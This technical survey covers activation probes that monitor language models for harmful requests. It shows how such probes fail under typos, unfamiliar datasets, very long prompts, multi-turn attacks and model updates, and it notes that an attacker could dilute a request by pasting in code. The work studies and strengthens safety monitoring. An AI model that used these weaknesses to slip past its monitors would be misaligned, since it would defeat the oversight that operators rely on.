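Because the disturbance fades within about 10 tokens, David and colleagues appended about 30 tokens of neutral text to the user's message and retrained the same linear probe to read the activation at the end of that text. Language models store intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them, so the system can reuse the results for the user's message when it processes the extra text. Because the system can discard the extra text after the reading and before the model starts its answer, the answer does not change.

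This probe had a recall of 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on misspelled ones, so typos lowered its recall by 0.6 points instead of 12. Retraining the original probe on misspelled examples still left a loss of 3.7 points. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

A probe can instead read many tokens at once. David and colleagues compared several designs from Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, using both the edits near the end and a harsher test with a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, at a 1% false-positive rate.

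| Tokens the probe reads | Edits near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Last 16, averaged | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All, averaged | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All, weighted by learned attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All, keeping only the highest values | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message dilutes the effect of a few damaged tokens, but it cannot avoid them when they occur throughout the message. Probes that weight or select tokens can rely on the less damaged ones. A more flexible classifier did not make up for reading only the last token, since a small neural network applied there lost 12.5 points. Probes that read every token have a separate weakness on very long prompts, which the Gemini team had to address.

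### Holding out whole datasets

All the recall figures for typing errors so far come from random splits, so they share the flaw of the usual recipe. David and colleagues therefore also ran hold-one-dataset-out tests, in which they trained each probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. Even without typos, AUC fell from 0.998 to an average of between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. These averages cover only the seven datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, because AUC can't be calculated without both.

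On the same seven datasets, the last-token probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 38.9%, compared with 97.4% under random splits. The unfamiliar source lowered recall by nearly five times as many points as the typing errors did. The broad training set helped less than its 29 sources might suggest, because most of them contained only harmful or only harmless prompts.

The results varied greatly between datasets. APIGen-MT consists of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, and all five designs wrongly flagged more than 97% of them at a threshold of 0.5. An operator would notice that many alerts on the first day. The opposite error, in which a probe misses nearly every harmful request from an unfamiliar source, is harder to notice because missed requests produce no alerts.

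On new datasets, the appended text raised the probe's recall on clean prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%. Typing errors then lowered recall by 4.5 points with the appended text and by 3.5 points without it, to about 43% and 35% respectively. Under random splits, typing errors had almost no effect on the probe with the appended text, but this did not hold on new datasets.

David and colleagues attribute the general decline to the probes having learned a mixture of intent and dataset style. However, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Fomin found a gap of 8 to 16 AUC points between random splits and held-out datasets that dataset-specific SAE features did not causally account for. Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts show that shortcuts exist, but Fomin's result suggests that finding and removing them may not be enough.

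### Whether SAE features transfer better

If each SAE feature stands for a concept, a probe that uses a few relevant features should depend less on accidents of the training data than one that uses the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mainly in Gemma-2-9B and on general text tasks rather than harmful prompts. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they selected the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baseline was a logistic regression on the whole activation.

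For eight tasks, they trained both probes on ordinary data and tested them on 300 examples of a different kind. They changed the language of three tasks, and in three others they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used extreme versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. The SAE probes often did worse than the baseline.

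Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the SAE probes' poor transfer. The probes might have picked up spurious features, which happened to differ between the classes in the training data, or the features might have been relevant but failed to work on the new data. To test the first explanation, they took three tasks on which the probes had transferred badly and kept the eight strongest features for each. One language model described each feature, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to put likely spurious ones last. The researchers then removed features from the bottom of the ranking.

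Reducing the probes from eight features to one raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and by 0.052 on another, far less than the change of data had lowered it. If spurious features had been the main problem, this reduction should have restored most of the lost performance. For the third task, identifying politicians, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

A single example supports the other explanation. One task was to tell whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the top-ranked feature was described as "mentions of living rooms". This feature alone had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. The researchers then had "living room" translated into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. Its description was accurate for the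 data it was based on but too broad beyond that data, as was the name of the indirect-object circuit.

SAE features were more useful for inspecting the data. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a punctuation feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But they could also find this flaw with the ordinary baseline, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest.

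### Training data without shortcuts

A probe in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) kept most of its value on new data without retraining. Each prompt lists several names, each with a task, followed by irrelevant text and a question about one name's task. The probe predicts the correct answer from the model's activation. If its prediction differs from the model's answer, the model has probably made a mistake. The researchers combined this disagreement with the probe's confidence into a score, then compared how well the score and the model's own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

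On data like the training data, the probe's score had a higher AUC than the model's confidence, by an average of 0.120 across six models. The researchers then froze the probe and changed one thing at a time: the names and tasks, the style of the irrelevant text, or the amount of interference. The advantage remained on all six models under each shift, averaging 0.100. When they combined two shifts, it remained on five models but reversed on OLMoE-1B-7B, where it had been smallest from the start. The shifts may also have made the model's confidence less reliable, so the probe could have lost more accuracy than the change in its advantage would indicate.

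Training data may explain the difference from the harmful-prompt probes. Ravulapalli and colleagues randomly assigned tasks to names in every prompt, so no name or writing style could predict the answer. A probe could do well only by detecting which task belonged to which name. Real harmful requests are harder to balance this way.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a study from the University of Washington and Anthropic, found that a classifier could often predict the labels of public safety datasets from the words alone. They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are examples that match except for the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. When a word kept appearing under only one label, they used it under the other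 label in later pairs.

On these datasets, the error of a probe, which they define as 1 − AUC, followed a regular pattern. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and $D$ labelled examples, it was approximately

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E(N)$ is the lowest error that a model of size $N$ allows, and 0.5 is the error from guessing. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 models, one probe design gave $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3400$. With these values, a model with 7 billion parameters has a minimum error of about 0.10. With 10,000 labels, the formula predicts an error of 0.14, or an AUC of 0.86. When fitted to the smaller models in a family, the formula predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

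Developers could use this to decide how many labels to collect for a new model. They could not use it to predict how well the probe will work on prompts from another source, because Wu and Wei's test examples came from the same six datasets as the training examples. Probes worked consistently better on their larger models, but in Wang and colleagues' tests on new datasets, probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama often did worse than those on the 8-billion-parameter version. It is not yet known whether probes trained on minimal pairs would do better in such tests.

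### Asking the model to classify the prompt

An easier remedy works with existing datasets. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment recognised harmful prompts when asked directly, so a developer can ask the model whether a prompt is harmful and run the probe on the resulting activation. David and Fomin, who also work for Zenity, appended an instruction telling the model to begin its response by labelling the input as malicious or benign. They tested this on 13 benchmarks and three open models, holding out one dataset at a time.

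| Appended text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The figures are average changes in AUC, in points out of 100, compared with no added text. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench, for example, Llama's AUC rose from 81 to 91. Qwen had little room for improvement. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones, so most of the improvement in ranking came from simply asking for a classification. Naming the real classes did help at a false-positive rate of 1%, where a monitor is likely to operate.

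Pooling probes, which read many tokens, also improved in most cases, though the best wording varied by probe design. Simply telling Llama to read the message carefully barely changed the average AUC, but lowered the AUC on Mosscap, a dataset of prompt injections, from 83 to 63.

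## Gemini's misuse probes and very long prompts

Probes that read every token of a message worked well despite typing errors near its end, but some of them fail when the message is very long. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several codebases, and a harmful request may take up only twenty of them. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that they ran into this problem while building probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's commercial models in 2025.

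The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because they resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming. Checking every prompt with a second language model as capable as the first might double the cost of the service. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

### Training on short prompts

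The training set is small. It has 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that become malicious over several turns. The researchers say that they also trained on harmless questions about cybersecurity, though their list of training data doesn't count these separately. Their overview of the data shows which kinds of prompt they used at each stage:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
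|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless security conversations | yes | no | yes |
| Long ordinary prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Jailbreaks and rewritten attacks | no | no | yes |

Even where a kind of prompt appears in all three columns, the researchers tried to make the test prompts different from the training prompts. They took ordinary prompts for training from one Google product and those for validation and testing from another, using only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for testing. This is a much harder test than the usual random split.

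The researchers left long prompts out of training because storing and loading the activations takes a lot of computing resources. To build the test prompts, they had Gemini recall public code repositories related to a short request, then combined the request and repositories into a prompt close to the maximum length. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The study therefore compares short prompts with nearly the longest possible ones and doesn't show at what length a probe begins to fail.

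The number of long attacks in the test set is unclear. One table lists 1,718, but the researchers also say they removed 1,711 of the original 2,147 because the same requests appeared in the training data, which leaves 436. With one exception, the miss rates they report for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the final set probably had 231 prompts.

The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. They also set the threshold on the validation data, using the weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. If the validation data contained only short prompts, as the overview indicates, nothing in this process would have warned them about a probe that fails on long ones. (The table of dataset sizes does list some long validation prompts, which is hard to square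 with the overview.)

### How long prompts dilute a harmful request

Each probe first calculates a score $s_j$ for every token $j$. The linear probe computes it directly from the activation, as $w \cdot h_j$, while the other designs first pass the activation through a small neural network. The designs then differ in how they pool the $n$ scores into one:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

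$$\text{attention} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{a_j}}$$

$$\text{maximum} = \max_{j}\; s_j$$

$$\text{rolling window} = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{a_j}}$$

Here $a_j$ is a second number that the probe calculates for each token, and it determines that token's weight. The last formula takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. Every design except the linear probe runs several copies of its formula in parallel, each with different learned parameters. The rolling-window probe that the researchers selected for further experiments runs ten copies.

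The selected probe did far better on long prompts than the two older designs:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

A simple example shows what went wrong with the mean. Suppose that the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +8 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is

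$$\frac{20 \times 8 - 80 \times 1}{100} = 0.8$$

and in a prompt of 100,000 tokens it is

$$\frac{20 \times 8 - 99{,}980 \times 1}{100{,}000} \approx -1.0$$

With a threshold of 0, the probe flags the first prompt and misses the second, although both contain the same request. The mean falls to zero at only 180 tokens. An attacker could exploit this without any skill by pasting in some code.

Attention delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If the probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one (a difference of 5 in $a_j$), the score in this example stays above zero until the prompt reaches about 24,000 tokens, which is much better than 180 but still far short of 900,000. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks, which is the reverse of their claim that attention pooling causes too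 many false alarms on long prompts.

An operator would have been unlikely to notice either failure. The mean probe flagged about 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so the presence of an attack in a long prompt barely raised the chance of an alert. On short prompts, the probe would have seemed to work normally.

The researchers' summary measure, a weighted test error, also hides much of the damage, because it counts false alarms so heavily that a probe can miss most long attacks and still get a respectable score. The error was 3.53% for the attention probe and 2.64% for the selected one, which looks like a modest difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper language model that they tried as a classifier, had a slightly higher error than the attention probe, at 3.71%, although it missed 55% of long attacks and the probe missed 88%.

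### False alarms from taking the maximum

Taking the maximum prevents dilution, because adding harmless tokens can't lower the highest score. But it can raise it, and every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose that a harmless ten-token window crosses the threshold with probability 1 in 100,000, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100,000 windows does so is

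$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

A prompt of 100 tokens has 91 such windows and about a 0.09% chance of a false alarm, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would think the probe almost perfect. Real windows aren't independent, because they overlap and neighbouring text is similar. The true chance of a false alarm on long prompts would therefore probably be lower than 63%, but it would still grow with length.

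One of the maximum-based probes in the study adds up the maxima from 20 parallel copies of the formula. It flagged 1.12% of short ordinary prompts and 82.14% of long ones. It also caught every long attack, but that means little because it flags most long prompts anyway. A version with fewer copies flagged 7.76% of long ordinary prompts and missed 0.4% of long attacks. Adding up more maxima may make the problem worse, since each maximum can rise with prompt length. But results for several maximum-based designs varied widely between training runs, so part of the gap between these two probes may be due to chance.

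An operator would at least notice so many false alarms, and could raise the threshold or switch the probe off for long prompts.

The rolling window is a compromise between the two. If the 20 harmful tokens from the earlier example are next to each other, some window lies entirely within them and scores +8 however long the prompt is. If a single harmless token scores +8 and its neighbours score −1, the window's average is only −0.1 with equal weights. Averaging therefore keeps isolated spikes from triggering the probe, but it could also make the probe miss harmful tokens spread thinly through a text.

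The selected probe missed 7 of 231 attacks, a rate of 3.03% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 6%. Oddly, it missed fewer long attacks than short ones. This may be because the long set contains different requests, or because a prompt with hundreds of thousands of windows has more chances to cross the threshold, even in a window that doesn't contain the attack.

### Attacks spread over several turns

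Real use differs from a short training prompt in more than length. In the multi-turn attacks, for example, a conversation begins with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and becomes openly malicious over several turns. The researchers generated these conversations artificially, along with similar ones that never become malicious.

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
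|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Moving average of linear scores | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The selected probe missed about a quarter of these attacks, three times its miss rate on short ones. The moving-average probe, which takes the highest value of a running average of the linear scores, missed far fewer but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. It seems to respond to the subject of cybersecurity more than to malicious intent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the conversations, missed half as many attacks as the selected probe but gave more false alarms. The false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from only 61 conversations, and the difference between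 11.48% and 19.67% is five conversations.

Better pooling helped less with multi-turn attacks than with long prompts, probably because the harmful request in a long prompt is all in one place and the probe only has to find it, while each message in a multi-turn attack may look acceptable alone. Detecting a multi-turn attack therefore depends on how far the model's activations at later tokens reflect the direction of the conversation. The 41 malicious conversations in the training set may also be too few to learn from. The study didn't test a larger number, so its results can't separate these explanations.

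### Training on long prompts or changing the pooling

When Kramár and colleagues trained the attention probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts. So the probe's design could handle long prompts once it had the right training data.

However, training cost 22 times as much. A probe needs the activation at every token. Gemini's size isn't public, but if each activation had 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, a prompt of a million tokens would take up about 8 gigabytes, compared with 8 megabytes for a prompt of a thousand. The full set of activations doesn't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the researchers had to build a system to move the data in and out. A developer would face the training cost again whenever a change to the model required a new probe.

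A new pooling rule avoids the need to train on long prompts, and the selected probe's overall test error of 2.64% is close to the 2.38% of the attention probe that was trained on them. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After generating about 2,500 designs, it produced a probe with an error of 2.53%. This probe takes both the highest and the lowest values across the tokens, although the researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the idea of taking a maximum.

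Neither probe saw a long prompt in training, but both were developed with long prompts in mind. AlphaEvolve's feedback included results on long prompts. The researchers designed the maximum-based probes, and then the rolling-window probe, because the attention probe had trouble with long prompts. The probes' success shows that a developer who knows about a shift can sometimes design for it without training the probe on it, but not that a probe will handle a shift nobody anticipated.

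The new pooling rules also aren't better in general. Kramár and colleagues tested the same designs on the open model Gemma-2-9B, using 12 public datasets where the training and test data were alike. The ordinary attention probe had a median AUC of 0.975, slightly above the 0.969 of versions that take a maximum. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found a larger disadvantage for taking the maximum on texts of up to 512 tokens. Reading only the last token gave an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens.

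In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum probe score across tokens did worse than the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUC. But the researchers had fitted the probe at the last token, so the result mainly shows that a developer can't run a probe built for one position on every token.

The maximum does better in studies of longer texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested methods for detecting hallucinations, or false statements, in long answers, and the maximum had the highest average AUC in all six conditions. With the model Mistral-Nemo, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points when answers were limited to 256 tokens to 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024, as would happen if dilution were weakening the mean. Length can't be the only factor, though, because *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026)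 found that the best rule varied even among tasks on single sentences. The maximum was best at detecting social and governance topics, and the last token was best at detecting environmental ones, perhaps because the signal for the harder topics is concentrated in a few words.

The choice of threshold also affects the results. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1 in their error measure, then raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. The change reduced the share of long attacks missed from 9.96% to 3.03% for the selected probe and from 30.30% to 4.76% for AlphaEvolve's probe. It also increased false alarms on long ordinary prompts, from 0.37% to 1.23% and from 0.25% to 1.72% respectively. Both weights are reasonable, but AlphaEvolve's probe handles long prompts well with a weight of 5 and rather badly with a weight of 1.

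### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

In the earlier example of a service with 100 attacks among a million prompts a day, the selected probe would catch about 91 short attacks. It would also raise about 7,000 false alarms (0.7% of ordinary prompts), so only one alert in 78 would be real.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt, and two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, determine what happens next:

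$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

To choose the thresholds, they start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then shift prompts to the probe, working inward from the highest and lowest probe scores and always choosing the end that adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model misclassifies.

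The best cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than either alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compare. They also give two different figures for the share of prompts that the best cascade sends to Flash, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

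A cascade can't correct a probe that is confidently wrong, so the pooling has to work first. In the dilution example, the long prompt with the harmful request scores −0.998 and a harmless prompt scores −1. To send the long prompt to the language model, the operator would have to lower $\tau_1$ so far that almost any small variation in score would send harmless prompts too, and the savings would disappear.

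The language model also makes errors on unfamiliar prompts. Flash Lite missed 55% of long attacks, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, and Flash missed 6.06%. The selected probe did better than all three on these attacks. Flash did better than the probe on multi-turn attacks. Because the probe and the language model make different mistakes, there is good reason to combine them, but a cascade helps only when the probe's score falls in the uncertain range on prompts the probe would get wrong.

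### What Google says about its deployed probes

Kramár and colleagues call Google's deployment of misuse probes successful, but they don't explain what success means. They don't say which probe design Google uses, which versions of Gemini the probe monitors, where the threshold is, whether a language model checks uncertain cases or what happens after an alert. They also give no error rates from live traffic. The deployed system could perform better than the selected probe, since Google may combine it with other safeguards, or worse, since real attacks may differ from the test set. Every design in the study missed some jailbreaks.

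In October 2026, Google published a safety report on a much newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, with a section on safeguards that operate while the model is in use. In his review of the report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists "introspection probes" among these safeguards, alongside language-model classifiers, text-matching rules and monitors that read the model's written reasoning. These are probably the same kind of probe as before, because Kramár and colleagues thank a team called Gemini Introspection for adding probes to Google's products. Google therefore seems to have kept using probes as one of several layers. Mowshowitz complains that Google keeps the details of its safeguards vague to protect trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell from this whether the new probes use rolling windows or how many long attacks they miss.

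## Monitors left unchanged after the model is updated

Gemini 4 Argon is a new model, so Google presumably had to train new probes for it. Between releases, developers make many smaller changes to a model and may be tempted to keep the same probes. An old probe still returns scores after such a change, but whether those scores are still accurate depends on how the update changed the activations.

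### What fine-tuning and quantisation change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA combines its small added matrices, $A$ and $B$, with an original weight matrix $W$ in this way:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $r$ is the rank, which sets how thin $A$ and $B$ are. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. These numbers can still have a large effect because they are trained to change the output. Developers can keep the added matrices separate while the model runs or merge them into $W$.

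Quantisation rounds the weights. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, allows only whole multiples of a step size $s$:

$$\hat{W} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(W/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

where $b$ is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight is 0.5, the step is about 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.071 at 4 bits. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0.098 in the first case and 0.071 in the second.

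Either kind of update turns an activation $h$ into a slightly different one, $h'$, and changes a frozen probe's score by $w \cdot (h' - h)$. If the change is the same for every prompt, only the threshold becomes wrong, but if it differs between harmful and harmless prompts, the ranking can become wrong too. Leaving the probe unchanged therefore assumes that the direction $w$ still separates the same two groups by about the same distance. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't enforce this, because it can adapt the model's later layers to a change in the earlier ones without updating the probe.

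### How often frozen probes failed

Evan Duan of the University of Michigan tested this assumption in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, a preprint from June 2026. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes and used them to score the same held-out prompts after each model update.

One of the four monitors detected harmful requests, and another detected personal information, such as names and addresses. A "refusal-compliance" monitor distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The fourth, for high-stakes situations, used prompts built from templates.

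The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters, merged versions of those adapters, and QLoRA, which trains an adapter on an already quantised model. The adapters taught general instruction-following, safe refusals, and the removal of personal information from text. There were five probes at each of six layers, and three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which gave 2,520 test cells in total.

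| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
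| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning does not depend on Duan's exact threshold for a serious drop. At any threshold from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of serious drops was below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan argues that developers design quantisation to preserve the model's outputs, which tends to preserve its activations too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

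The exact percentages are less certain than the number of cells suggests. The study's 95% confidence interval for LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats the 720 cells as independent, but they come from only six fine-tuned models. The merged versions add almost no new evidence because they failed in nearly the same cells as the unmerged ones.

The LoRA and QLoRA results also differ in training data. The LoRA figure averages three adapters, while the QLoRA figure comes from the safety adapter alone, and some monitors were much more sensitive to safety training than to the other kinds. The training data, rather than the quantised base, may therefore explain part of the difference between 43% and 54%.

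The frequency of serious drops, meaning falls in AUC of at least 0.05, varied even more between monitors than between updates. Serious drops occurred in 57% of cells for privacy, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These rates include the quantised models, which account for only 16 of the 768 serious drops. In the fine-tuned models alone, AUC must have dropped seriously in at least 82% of cells for privacy and at most 12% for refusal.

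Duan suggests that fine-tuning may displace personal information more easily than a broad concept such as harm, because personal information is a fine surface detail. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also retrained how the model handles personal information, but three retrained its refusals and the refusal probes barely changed. A simpler factor may be that the privacy probes were weaker to begin with. Their median AUC before any update was 0.848, compared with 0.993 for the refusal probes.

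### Small losses of AUC and larger losses of recall

For three of the four monitors, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell several times as much as AUC did. The table gives median changes across all updates, in points out of 100.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −2.4 | −10.0 | −8.7 |
| High-stakes situations | −1.4 | −11.7 | −6.9 |
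| Privacy | −8.9 | −6.7 | −13.8 |
| Refusal | −0.5 | −3.3 | −1.7 |

Half of the cells for high-stakes situations lost more than 11 points of recall, but only 21% of them met Duan's criterion for a serious drop in AUC. A developer who used that criterion to decide when to retrain a probe would leave many weakened monitors in use.

Privacy is the exception at a 1% false-positive rate, probably because those probes had little recall to lose. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a recall of only about 19% at that rate. The recall figures are also rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples. A 1% false-positive rate therefore allows only one or two false alarms, and the threshold depends on a handful of prompts.

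### Drift and erasure

A probe can lose accuracy because the model represents the property less clearly (erasure) or because it represents it along a different direction (drift). The old probe's score doesn't show which has happened.

Suppose that harmful prompts have a mean of +1 along the probe's direction and harmless ones have a mean of −1, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has a mean of $d = 2$ and a variance of 2, so

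$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now an update rotates the axis that separates the classes by 60 degrees, which halves the separation that the old probe registers, so $d = 1$ and AUC falls to $\Phi(0.71) \approx 0.76$. A probe trained on the new activations finds the rotated axis and gets 0.92 again. If the update had instead left the axis in place and moved the means to +0.5 and −0.5, the old probe would also score 0.76, but retraining wouldn't help.

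| Update | Old probe's AUC | Retrained probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Axis rotated by 60 degrees (drift) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Separation halved (erasure) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Recall also falls more in this example, from 37% to 9% at a 1% false-positive rate. An operator who kept the old threshold would get a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 3.4%, because the rotation also brings harmless scores closer to zero. The number of alerts would more than triple, so the failure would be visible, but the operator might mistake it for a wave of attacks. An update that also lowered every score could cancel the increase and hide the problem.

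Duan's results point to drift. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations, and the median probe regained 98.1% of the lost AUC. Repeating the safety fine-tuning with different random seeds gave similar losses, so a single unlucky adapter doesn't explain them. Reading only the prompt doesn't explain them either, because probes that read the model's response lost more AUC (0.082 compared with 0.030), although Duan checked this in only 12 cells.

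### Repairing a probe without labels

Retraining requires labelled examples. If the property has only drifted, a developer can instead convert the new activations back into the old form and leave the probe as it is. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, which gives pairs of activations $h_i$ and $h'_i$, and looks for a matrix $A$ that turns the new ones into the old ones. A natural way to choose it is least squares:

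$$\min_A \sum_i \|A h'_i - h_i\|^2$$

The frozen probe then scores $A h'$ instead of $h'$. In the worked example, $A$ would rotate $h'$ back by 60 degrees and restore the AUC of 0.92. $A$ couldn't undo erasure, because stretching the axis to restore the old separation would stretch the noise by the same factor.

Duan fitted one such map for each model, update and layer, using prompts that were not in the monitors' test data. All four monitors at a layer could share the map. Of 216 cells in this experiment, 105 needed no repair and realignment repaired the other 111. Random rotations and maps fitted to randomly shuffled pairs both made the probes worse, so the repair depended on the correct pairing.

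The definition of a repair was lenient. A cell counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. The reported averages are much better than this threshold requires. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the best realignment brought them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. But Duan judged the repairs by AUC, and AUC and recall behaved differently under the same updates, so a developer should also check recall.

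Realignment also requires either the old model or a stored set of its activations, and the map may not work for prompts very different from those used to fit it. The evidence comes from one author and two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, independently used maps of this general kind to transfer SAEs between models of different sizes, which makes it more plausible that such maps will work elsewhere. Two versions of the same model should usually be easier to match than two separately trained ones.

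Another way to cope with drift is to build a probe that doesn't depend on absolute directions. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm describe each prompt by its angles to a few hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors:

$$r_i = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}\right)$$

Here $g(x)$ joins the activations from every layer for prompt $x$ into one long vector, and $a_i$ is the $i$-th anchor. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model, again without labels. If the update rotates all the activations together, the angles between them stay the same, and so do the probe's inputs.

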